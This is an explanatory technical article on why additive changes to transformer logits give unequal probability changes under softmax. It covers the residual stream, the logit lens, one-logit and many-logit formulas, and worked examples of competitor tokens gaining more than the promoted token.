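# Why additive logit changes do not give predictable probability changes in language models

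## From layer outputs to logits to probabilities

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the full list of scores into probabilities. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to those scores. Because softmax is non-linear, the same addition can leave a token's probability almost unchanged or move it by tens of percentage points. This mismatch matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce which outputs.

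A typical tokeniser splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word. It treats the space before a word as part of the token, so " Paris" and "Paris" are separate vocabulary entries with separate scores. Rarer words take more tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model computes a prediction at every position in the prompt, but only the prediction at the last position, "is", matters here, where the expected continuation is " Paris".

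### The residual stream

Each position starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table with one row per token. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, this vector has 1,600 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, ranging from 12 to 96 or more according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each block has an attention layer, whose several heads can bring in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately.

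Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, who happen to illustrate their method with the same prompt about France, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + \Delta\text{mlp}^{(\ell)}$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector on arrival at layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are what attention and the MLP add. The running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector that one component adds is its write. GPT-2's 48 blocks therefore make 96 writes at each position, and one can split the attention writes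 further, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add too.

Suppose a head in some middle block copies information about France from the position of "France" to the position of "is", and a later MLP responds by adding a vector that favours "Paris". Both outputs stay in the sum unless a later component adds something that cancels them. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

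### From the stream to the logits

After the last block comes the final normalisation, which rescales the residual vector to a standard size. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual version, layer norm, as

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a gain and an offset learned in training. Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3, the models in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean or adding an offset.

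The unembedding matrix then turns the normalised vector into one logit per vocabulary token. The matrix holds one vector for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised vector, calculated by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. Many models reuse the embedding table as this matrix. A token has the same vector for all its meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "bug", whose logit is computed from the same vector whether the text is about insects or software.

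A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain respect sums in the same way, and so does dividing by $\sigma$, provided that the divisor is the same number for every term. With the divisor fixed at a value $s$, the logit $z_v$ of a token $v$ is

$$z_v = b_v + \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot x_0}{s} + \sum_c \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot w_c}{s}$$

In this formula $x_0$ is the embedding, $w_c$ is the write of component $c$, and $\tilde u_v$ is the token's unembedding vector with the gain and mean subtraction folded in. The constant $b_v$ comes from the offset and is zero in models that have none. Each write therefore adds a fixed amount to each logit, regardless of the other writes. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the same sum without the normalisation, with attention terms, MLP terms and an embedding term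 each multiplied by the token's column of the unembedding.

In a real model, the divisor depends on the whole residual vector, so every write changes it a little, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring* therefore treats a fixed rescaling as an approximation. Some models also apply a non-linear cap to the logits after the unembedding, which is why He et al. left two Gemma-4 models out of their main comparison. The formula also counts only the direct effect of a write on the output. The head that copied information about France may add almost nothing directly to the "Paris" logit but cause the later MLP to add a lot, and the formula attributes that contribution to the MLP.

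A made-up model with four tokens and two layers shows the bookkeeping. The numbers are contributions to the logits at the position of "is".

| | Lyon | a | the | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first row has some basis in how transformers work. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. In larger models, the direct path still seems to carry some of this information, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Similarly, an article is a good guess after "is".

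### Softmax and the units

Softmax raises the number $e$, about 2.72, to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. For the logits [1, 2, 3, 4], the exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. Dividing each by their total, about 84.8, gives probabilities of about [0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64].

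Adding 5 to every logit gives [6, 7, 8, 9]. This multiplies each exponential, and therefore their total, by $e^5$ (about 148). The factor cancels, so the probabilities do not change. Only differences between logits affect the output, so if a layer raises the logit of Paris by 2, the effect depends on what the layer does to the other logits. If it raises them all by 2, the probabilities stay the same.

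The same four tokens can serve for the rest of the vocabulary of the subject.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.644 | −0.44 | 0.59 | 1 |
| the | 3 | 0.237 | −1.44 | −1.17 | 2 |
| a | 2 | 0.087 | −2.44 | −2.35 | 3 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.032 | −3.44 | −3.41 | 4 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is never above zero and approaches zero as the token becomes certain. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the probability of the token divided by the probability of any other token, and are zero when the probability is one half. Statisticians call the log-odds the "logit", but in a language model a token's logit and its log-odds are different numbers. "Paris", for example, has a logit of 4 and log-odds of 0.59. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the log-odds.

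A logit difference is one token's logit minus another's. All of these quantities are measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and adding one nat to the difference multiplies the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by about 2.72. "Paris" is one nat above "the", so its probability of 0.644 is 2.72 times the 0.237 for "the". Differences in real models can be far larger. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", He and colleagues show that Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 nats above "insect", which makes "bug" roughly 700 million times as probable.

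Rank is a token's place in the vocabulary sorted by logit, with rank 1 the highest. Softmax never changes the order, so sorting by probability gives the same ranks. The meaning of a rank depends on which tokens a paper sorts. Rank 4 among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is close to the top, but *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the four answer options of a multiple-choice question, so rank 4 there is last.

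### The logit lens

Because every layer adds to the same vector, one can stop partway and apply the last steps early. This is the logit lens, and the procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual vector at one position after some layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the final normalisation to that vector.
3. Multiply by the unembedding to get one logit per token.
4. Apply softmax, or just sort the logits.

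In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the reading at layer $\ell$ is $\text{Softmax}(\text{LN}(h_\ell)W_U)$, which at the last layer is the model's actual output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-logits" for the intermediate scores, which give the prediction the model would make if later layers added nothing to the residual stream.

The idea comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2. The readings made sense well before the last layer. They were sometimes nonsense in very early layers, then became words of the right general kind, and then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses included "enormous" and "massive", which were wrong but plausible. After "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, while the actual next word was "billion".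 The final top-ranked token was usually already near the top by the middle layers.

nostalgebraist observed that a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, but the lens would then produce gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector's coordinates unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours spreading a computation over many small steps. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) justifies the lens on the grounds that the stream is a sum of contributions from each layer and the map from stream to logits is approximately linear.

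Neither argument guarantees that an early layer stores its information in a form that the unembedding can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds the plain lens uninterpretable in earlier layers for this reason and, like the older tuned lens, corrects for the change of coordinates with a fitted map. nostalgebraist's post gives an example of information that the lens misses. GPT-2 was given a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and it correctly predicted "plasma" at the second occurrence. Under the lens, the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. Since the model copied the word, it must have had some usable trace of it earlier, but in a form that the unembedding could not read.

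The opposite also happens, when a word is easy to read at intermediate layers but the model never outputs it. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the list "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers, though the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The lens can't show whether the model used "steward" to reach its answer, because it reads each layer using the model's own last steps, and the later layers may not use what those steps read out.

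### Where the addition stops

In the four-token model, with the divisor still fixed, the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 3.4% from the embedding alone, 8.3% after layer 1 and 64.4% after layer 2. Layer 1 added one nat to the logit for "Paris" and layer 2 added three. Layer 1 raised the probability by about 5 percentage points and layer 2 raised it by 56, so three times the logit contribution had more than eleven times the effect on probability. Neither layer changed the logit for "the", yet its probability fell from 68% to 61% and then to 24%.

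*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the same difficulty for existing methods of dividing a prediction among layers. In some of these methods, the layers' contributions add up to the total change in logits, but after softmax they no longer add up to the change in probability, "precisely the quantity one usually cares about". Someone who asks how much layer 2 raised the chance of "Paris" wants the 56-percentage-point increase, which can't be calculated from the three-nat logit change alone.

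## Calculating the probability change when one logit moves

If only one token's logit moves, the size of the move and the token's starting probability determine exactly how much its probability changes. For example, layer 2 of the four-token model raised the logit of "Paris" by three nats and left the other logits alone. In practice, the "logit bias" setting in OpenAI's API lets a developer add a value between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before the model samples.

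### The one-logit formula

Let $z$ be the token's logit and $S$ the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The token's probability is $p = e^z/(e^z+S)$, and the other tokens share the remaining $1-p = S/(e^z+S)$. Raising the logit by $d$ multiplies $e^z$ by $e^d$ and leaves $S$ as it was. Dividing the top and bottom by the old total, $e^z+S$, gives the new probability:

$$p' = \frac{e^{z+d}}{e^{z+d}+S} = \frac{p\,e^d}{1-p+p\,e^d}$$

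$S$ has dropped out, so we can calculate the change without knowing the other logits. A given logit change moves a token at 10% by the same amount whether one other token holds the remaining 90% or thousands share it. The other tokens' probabilities are all divided by the denominator on the right, so the ratios among them stay the same.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) derives a version of the inverse formula, which recovers a model's ordinary probabilities from outputs with a known bias. For a single biased token, it reduces to $p = p'/(p' + e^d(1-p'))$.

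The result is simpler in odds. Dividing $p'$ by $1-p'$ gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^d\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and taking logarithms shows that the token's log-odds rise by exactly $d$, whatever the starting point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, prove this as a theorem and give it as one reason for measuring their experiments in log-odds. They introduce it loosely, as a fact about how much the probability changes, but the proof concerns log-odds.

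### What two nats buy

If a token's log-odds are $x$, its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This logistic curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Adding a fixed amount to the token's logit raises $x$ by that amount, but the increase in $p$ depends on the starting value of $x$. For example, if a token starts at 1%, adding 2 nats to its logit five times raises its probability to 7%, 36%, 80%, 97% and then 99.6%.

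The table shows a single addition of 2 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4, from seven starting points.

| Start | End | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06 | −9.21 to −7.21 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | −4.60 to −2.60 | 1.94 |
| 10% | 45.1% | 35.1 | −2.20 to −0.20 | 1.51 |
| 27% | 73.2% | 46.2 | −0.99 to 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 0 to 2 | 0.57 |
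| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 2.20 to 4.20 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 4.60 to 6.60 | 0.01 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They don't give the baselines, but we can calculate them from the formula. The gain is 1 point for a token that starts at about 0.16%, and 40 points for one that starts at about 13.5%.

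A 2-nat rise in log-odds increases the probability by at most 46.2 points. This happens when the move is centred on the steepest part of the curve, from log-odds of −1 (26.9%) to +1 (73.1%). For a rise of $d$ nats, the largest possible gain is $\tanh(d/4)$, or about 24 points for 1 nat and 76 points for 4. This limit can be used to check reported results. For instance, a gain of 60 points requires a rise of at least about 2.8 nats, the distance from 20% to 80%.

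### The slope of the curve

For very small changes, only the slope matters. Differentiating $p = e^z/(e^z+S)$ with $S$ held fixed gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^z S}{(e^z+S)^2} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, so raising the logit by 0.01 nats raises the probability by about 0.25 percentage points. The slope is 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$.

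Near 0% and 100%, a token's logit must therefore change more to move its probability by one percentage point. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% takes 9.2 nats. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 of them, so less than half of the logit increase produces 80 of the 98 points. Above 99%, the probability rises even more slowly. Wang and colleagues calculate that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 nats, about as much as going from 1% to 99%, for a gain of less than one point.

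The same curve appears in logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes by adding up contributions on the log-odds scale. The textbook chapter *Logistic regression* gives the example of a 0.4 step in log-odds, which raises a probability from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only 93% and from 7% to only 10%. Its rule of thumb is to divide a coefficient by 4 to get an upper limit on its effect on the probability. In its model of the 1992 US election, each step up a five-point income scale added 0.33 to the log-odds of preferring Bush to Clinton, and therefore at most 8 percentage points to the probability. The rule also works for logits. For a change of 2 nats, it gives a limit of 50 percentage points, a little above the true maximum of 46.

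*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports what amounts to a natural experiment on this slope. The order in which a GPU does its arithmetic depends on what else it is processing, and rounding makes the logits depend slightly on that order. The researchers gave four models the same questions 50 times, alongside varying sets of other questions, and compared the predictions up to the point where the generated texts diverged. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, but hardly at all when they were near 0 or 1. The pattern was the same across models and GPUs from two manufacturers.

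The variation that Fu and colleagues report matches $p(1-p)$ clearly near 0 and 1 but only roughly in between. They describe it as largely independent of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas the slope $p(1-p)$ nearly triples between 0.1 and 0.5. The slope can only be a guide here because it assumes that one logit moves, and rounding changes every logit at once. They also describe a token with probability near zero as almost insensitive to small logit changes. This is true in percentage points, but in relative terms such a token is about as sensitive as it can be, because raising its logit by 0.1 makes it about 10% more probable.

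### Log-probability and saturation

Log-probability captures that relative change. Since $\ln p = z - \ln(e^z+S)$, its slope is

$$\frac{d\ln p}{dz} = 1-p$$

For an unlikely token, $1-p$ is close to one, so each nat added to the logit adds almost a full nat to the log-probability. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* makes the equivalent point about statistics in general, that log-odds turn into simple logarithms at low probabilities. The effects of two successive additions therefore nearly add up. If a token at 0.01% receives 1 nat and then another, its log-probability rises by almost exactly 1 nat each time.

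As $p$ approaches one, the slope falls towards zero, which is called saturation. The exact gain in log-probability is $d - \ln(1-p+pe^d)$, and the subtracted term grows with the starting probability, as the last column of the table shows. A log-probability also can't rise above zero, so a token at 50% can gain at most 0.69 nats however much a layer adds to its logit, and a token at 99% can gain at most 0.01. In an example experiment by Heimersheim and Nanda on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the log-probability of the right answer levels off after layer 17. They point out that the model's confidence can still increase a lot after that.

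In *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yu (2023) scores components by the increase in log-probability because these increases are nearly additive. Yu observes that the same vector raises a token's probability much less when added at a lower layer than at an upper one, which makes a score based on probability unfair to lower layers. The gain is smaller because the right answer usually starts from a lower probability in early layers. An equally improbable token in the last layer would gain just as little under the formula. A score based on log-probability still favours components that act while the token is unlikely, and it gives a low score to one that raises the token's probability from 90% to 99%.

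*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model by adding the same learned biases to its logits at every step, but their effect on probability depends on the text so far. To summarise the effect, the paper averages the change in a token's log-probability over the positions where the model generates it. A bias of 2 nats on a single token would raise its log-probability by 1.94 at a position where the token began at 1%, but by only 0.09 where it began at 90%. The average fairly measures the bias's effect in those texts but not its size, since a large bias on a token that was already nearly certain gets a low score.

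### The calculation step by step

When only one logit moves, the safest method is to go through log-odds:

1. Record the token's probability $p$ before the change.
2. Convert it to log-odds, $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Add $d$, or subtract if the logit falls.
4. Convert back with $p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+d)}}$.

In the four-token model, the probability of "Paris" before layer 2 is 8.3%, or −2.41 in log-odds. Layer 2 adds three nats, which gives 0.59, and converting back gives 64.4%, the same as a full softmax over all four tokens. The method is slightly off for layer 1, which added one nat to both "Paris" and "Lyon". Starting from 3.4%, it gives 8.7% instead of the correct 8.3% because it leaves out the increase for "Lyon".

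The same steps show what a logit bias will do. According to OpenAI's help page, a bias of −100 will in most cases block a token, 100 makes the model select only that token, and values like −1 and 1 have a smaller effect. A bias of 1 raises a token's probability from 1% to 2.7%, or from 50% to 73%. It has no fixed effect on how often the token appears, because the token's starting probability changes with every new word of context.

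Rounding can make step 2 inaccurate. A probability printed as 99.9% could be anything from 99.85% to 99.95%, a range of 1.1 nats in log-odds. One printed as 100.0% can't be converted at all. If the logits are available, it is better to calculate the log-odds directly, as $z - \ln S$.

### Two common mistakes

A gain in probability correctly describes the change in a model's output, but it doesn't show how much a component raised the token's logit unless the starting probability is also given. An eight-point gain could be a move from 46% to 54%, which takes a logit increase of 0.32 nats, or from 1% to 9%, which takes 2.28 nats, about seven times as much.

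The choice of scale can change a ranking, as in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and told it not to say an irrelevant word, "floor". It answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Adding "from California" to the description of the assistant cut this to 17.7%, because parts of the model that suppress forbidden words now suppressed the answer. They then restored some of those parts to their earlier values, one group after another. The log-odds below are calculated from their probabilities.

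| Parts restored | Probability of "California" | Added points | Added log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | – | – |
| Top attention head | 37.3% | 19.6 | 1.02 |
| Top three heads | 59.9% | 22.6 | 0.92 |
| Top three heads and top four MLPs | 94.3% | 34.4 | 2.40 |

The second and third heads together changed the probability of "California" by more percentage points than the first head did, even though they changed its log-odds less, because they acted on the steepest part of the curve. The MLPs contributed more than twice as much as the first head in log-odds but less than twice as much in percentage points. Restoring a head can change many logits at once, so these figures are net changes in the log-odds of "California", not the amounts added to its logit.

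An average over many prompts can hide these differences. If half of the prompts start at 10% and half at 99%, adding 2 nats raises the probability by about 35 points in the first half and 1 point in the second, so the average increase of 18 points describes neither. Statisticians disagree about whether to report such averages. Norton and Dowd, in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, generally prefer them to odds ratios, even though each case's effect is the coefficient multiplied by $p(1-p)$ and so depends on its baseline. Their main objection to odds ratios is that an estimated coefficient changes when a researcher adds another explanatory variable, even an unrelated one, because the regression scales the coefficient by the variation that remains unexplained. This objection doesn't apply to language models, which compute their logits directly, without unexplained variation.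 The average is still reasonable for practical questions, such as how much more often users will see a word, as long as the test prompts resemble the ones users will write.

The other mistake is to measure the slope at one point and extend it in a straight line. At 1% the slope is about one point per nat, so a straight line puts the token at 6% after 5 nats, but the formula gives 60%. At 90% the error goes the other way. The slope is nine points per nat, so a straight line puts the token at 108% after 2 nats, when it actually reaches 98.5%. When the logit increases from a starting probability below 50%, the line is at first too low, because the curve is still getting steeper. From a starting probability above 50%, the line is always too high.

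The linear approximation is accurate for small logit changes. If the logit moves by 0.1 nats, the error is at most 0.05 percentage points. If it moves by 1 nat, the error can be nearly 5 percentage points.

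## Explaining why a competitor gains more than the promoted token

The one-logit formula rarely fits a real layer, because one write changes tens of thousands of logits at once. The promoted token is the one whose probability we want to follow and whose logit the write raises. A competitor is any other token with a substantial share of the probability before or after the write. If the write also raises a competitor's logit, the competitor can gain more probability than the promoted token, even if its logit rises less.

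Related tokens often rise together. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split the output of each MLP into thousands of smaller vectors and, for a sample of them, listed the 30 tokens each vector favoured most. One vector in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom". Graduate students searched the lists for patterns and assigned 37% of the tokens in GPT-2's lists to a shared concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

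Yu found something similar for "The capital of France is" in a 16-layer model. Most of the MLP vectors that promoted "Paris" had city-related words among their top-ranked tokens, so they could easily promote "London" too. The outputs that separated "Paris" from "London" came from the last four attention layers, which read from the position of "France".

### The many-logit formula

Let $d_j$ be the change in the logit of token $j$, or its boost, which may be negative. The write turns $e^{z_j}$ into $e^{z_j}e^{d_j}$. Dividing top and bottom by the old total, as before, gives

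$$p_i' = \frac{e^{z_i+d_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+d_j}} = \frac{p_i\,e^{d_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{d_j}}$$

The sum on the right is an average of the multipliers $e^{d_j}$, weighted by the probabilities before the write. A token's new probability is its old probability times its own multiplier, divided by this average.

Layer 1 of the four-token model added one nat to the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon", which each had a probability of 3.4%, and nothing to those of the other two tokens. The average multiplier is 1.117, so the probability of "Paris" rises to 3.4% × 2.718 / 1.117, or 8.3%, the correct figure that the one-logit method did not give.

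Taking logarithms gives a simple rule for which tokens gain:

$$\ln p_i' - \ln p_i = d_i - T, \qquad T = \ln \sum_j p_j\,e^{d_j}$$

The threshold $T$ is the same for every token. A token gains probability if its boost is above $T$ and loses probability if its boost is below. Because $T$ comes from an average, it lies between the smallest and largest boosts. Unless all the boosts are equal, the token with the largest boost therefore gains probability and the one with the smallest loses it. For tokens in between, the result depends on how probability was distributed before the boosts. If most of it was on tokens with large boosts, $T$ is high, and even a token with a positive boost can lose probability.

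### The small-change form

For small boosts, $e^{d}$ is close to $1+d$, and the formula simplifies to

$$p_i' - p_i \approx p_i\,(d_i - \bar d), \qquad \bar d = \sum_j p_j\,d_j$$

where $\bar d$ is the probability-weighted mean of all the boosts. Lee-Jenkins (2025), in *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*, derives the same expression from the many-logit formula. The bracket determines whether the token gains or loses, and the size of the change is proportional to the token's present probability. If two tokens at 1% and 30% each have a boost 0.1 nats above the mean, the first gains 0.1 points and the second gains 3.

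Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, give the slope of every token's probability with respect to every logit. The slope is $p_i(1-p_i)$ for the token's own logit, as in the S-curve of the one-logit case, and $-p_i p_j$ for another token's logit. A small boost to the logit of a competitor at 50% therefore lowers the probability of a token at 5% at a rate of 2.5 percentage points per nat.

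With large boosts, this approximation can predict the wrong direction of change. The exponential gives extra weight to large boosts, so $T$ is never below $\bar d$ and can be well above it. Suppose three tokens at 5%, 50% and 45% receive boosts of 1.2, 2 and 0. The weighted mean is 1.06, so the approximation predicts that the 5% token will gain 0.7 points. But $T$ is 1.46, which is more than the token's boost of 1.2, so the token falls to 3.9%.

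### A larger gain from a smaller boost

Suppose that, partway through a model, "Paris" has a probability of 1%, "London" has 30%, and all other tokens share the remaining 69%. A write adds 2 nats to the logit of "Paris", 1 nat to the logit of "London" and nothing to the rest.

| Token | Before | Boost (nats) | Before × multiplier | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1% | 2 | 0.074 | 4.7% | +3.7 |
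| London | 30% | 1 | 0.815 | 51.6% | +21.6 |
| All others | 69% | 0 | 0.690 | 43.7% | −25.3 |
| Total | 100% | – | 1.579 | 100% | 0 |

The threshold is the logarithm of 1.579, or 0.46 nats. The boosts to "Paris" and "London" both exceed it, so both tokens gain probability at the expense of the other tokens, whose logits did not change. "London" gains almost six times as many percentage points as "Paris" with half the boost.

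"London" gained more percentage points than "Paris" because it started out 30 times as probable. The write made "Paris" 4.7 times as probable as before and "London" only 1.7 times, so "London" was still 11 times as probable as "Paris" afterward. In log-odds, "Paris" rose by 1.58 nats and "London" by 0.91. To gain as many percentage points as "London", "Paris" would have needed a boost of about 3.4 nats.

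The boost to "London" also limited the rise in the probability of "Paris". If the logit of "Paris" alone had risen, its probability would have reached 6.9% instead of 4.7%.

### A promoted token that loses probability

Now suppose "Paris" starts at 5%, "London" at 50% and the rest at 45%, and the boosts are 0.5, 2 and 0. The average multiplier is 4.23, so $T$ is 1.44 nats, well above the 0.5 boost to "Paris". "London" rises to 87.4%, the rest fall to 10.6%, and "Paris" falls to 2.0% although its logit rose.

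Based on the slopes, the boost to "Paris" alone would add about 2.4 percentage points to its probability, but the boost to "London" takes away about 5. The estimated net loss is therefore 2.6 points, compared with an actual loss of 3. "Paris" would have needed a boost of 1.47 nats to stay at 5%.

The same thing happens in multinomial logit, a regression model that applies softmax to the scores of three or more outcomes. Rodríguez gives an example in which people are in school, at home or at work. Among people with the same education and work experience, the probability of working relative to being in school is higher for Black people than for others. But the probability of being at home relative to being in school differs more, and is 2.25 times as high for Black people. As a result, the average predicted probability of working is lower for Black people (72.8%) than for others (77.1%). Rodríguez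 concludes that the model's coefficients describe only relative probabilities, and that finding the actual probabilities takes a further calculation.

Geva and colleagues tried to use this competition to make GPT-2 less toxic. They found ten MLP vectors that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the vectors' coefficients at a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Blocking a list of words reduced it only to 46.9%. The vectors may also have lowered the logits of toxic words directly, and they changed the input to later layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from competition.

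### The same write five times

Suppose five layers in a row make the same write in the earlier example, where "Paris" starts at 1% and "London" at 30%. Each layer adds 2 nats to "Paris", 1 nat to "London" and nothing to the rest.

| Writes so far | Paris | London | All others | Threshold for latest write | Logit of Paris minus London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.0% | 69.0% | – | −3.4 |
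| 1 | 4.7% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 0.46 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 15.8% | 64.2% | 20.0% | 0.78 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 56.1% | 6.4% | 1.14 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 63.6% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 1.47 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 83.0% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 1.73 | 1.6 |

"London" rises to 64% and then falls to 17%, although every write raises its logit by 1 nat. At first, most of the probability is on tokens with no boost, so the threshold is below 1 nat and "London" gains. As probability moves to "Paris" and "London", the threshold rises. By the third write it is 1.14 nats, so "London" loses probability.

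The threshold rises because each write moves probability towards the tokens with larger boosts. Gao and Pavel prove that softmax is monotone, which implies that a write cannot lower the weighted mean of its own boosts. In this example, the mean rises from 0.32 before the first write to 1.83 after the fifth.

Evolutionary game theory uses the same mathematics. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) presents the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its current share multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. A strategy with a middling payoff can spread while most of its rivals do worse, then shrink once a better strategy has raised the average. The paper also describes Hedge, a learning algorithm that adds up each action's payoffs over time and applies softmax to the totals, just as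 a language model adds up its layers' contributions to the logits and applies softmax to the result.

Lee-Jenkins claims that repeated updates with fixed scores converge to the softmax of those scores. The example contradicts this, because another five identical writes would raise "Paris" to 99.9%, and further writes would bring it ever closer to 100%. In general, when the boosts are constant, the probability of the token with the largest boost approaches 100%. The small-change formula does not depend on the mistaken claim.

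Each write in the example increases the logit difference between "Paris" and "London" by exactly one nat, so the difference rises in a straight line. No component suppresses "London" or corrects an early mistake. If a later layer had started to suppress "London", its boosts would differ from those of the earlier layers. Someone who saw only the probabilities could easily miss this and might search for such a component, because the probability of "London" rises over the first few layers and then falls as "Paris" overtakes it.

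### A disagreement about positive scores

Geva and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which a positive boost always raises a token's probability. They consider one of the small vectors that make up an MLP's output, $mv$, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $m$ is a coefficient that depends on the input. When the model adds it to the residual vector $x$, they write the new probability of a token $w$ as

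$$p(w \mid x+mv) \propto \exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\exp(e_w\cdot mv)$$

Here $e_w$ is the token's unembedding vector, and the formula leaves out the final normalisation. The score $e_w\cdot mv$ is the boost discussed earlier in this section. The proportionality sign absorbs the softmax divisor, which they describe as constant. They conclude that a positive score increases the token's probability and a negative score decreases it.

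Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers* that this leaves out the other tokens. A token's probability depends on its score relative to the other tokens' scores. Boosts of [3, 1, 1, 1] and [6, 4, 4, 4] have the same effect, because the second list is the first with 3 added to every entry.

In a post explaining the paper, Yu gives an example with three tokens whose logits are [1, 2, 3], so the third token has a probability of 0.67. Yu then adds either [1, 4, 5] or [4, 1, 5]. Both lists raise the third token's logit by 5, and softmax of either list alone gives that token the same probability, 0.721. But adding [1, 4, 5] raises its probability to 0.878, while adding [4, 1, 5] raises it to 0.946. The third token gains less from [1, 4, 5] because the boost of 4 goes to a stronger competitor, which starts with 24% of the probability rather than 9%.

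The proportionality is still correct for comparing tokens within one distribution. They all share the same divisor, so it cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_w'}{p_u'} = \frac{p_w}{p_u}\,e^{d_w-d_u}$$

But adding the vector also changes the divisor, so you can't tell from the proportionality whether a given token's probability will rise or fall. "Paris" had a positive score in the example where its probability fell from 5% to 2.0%.

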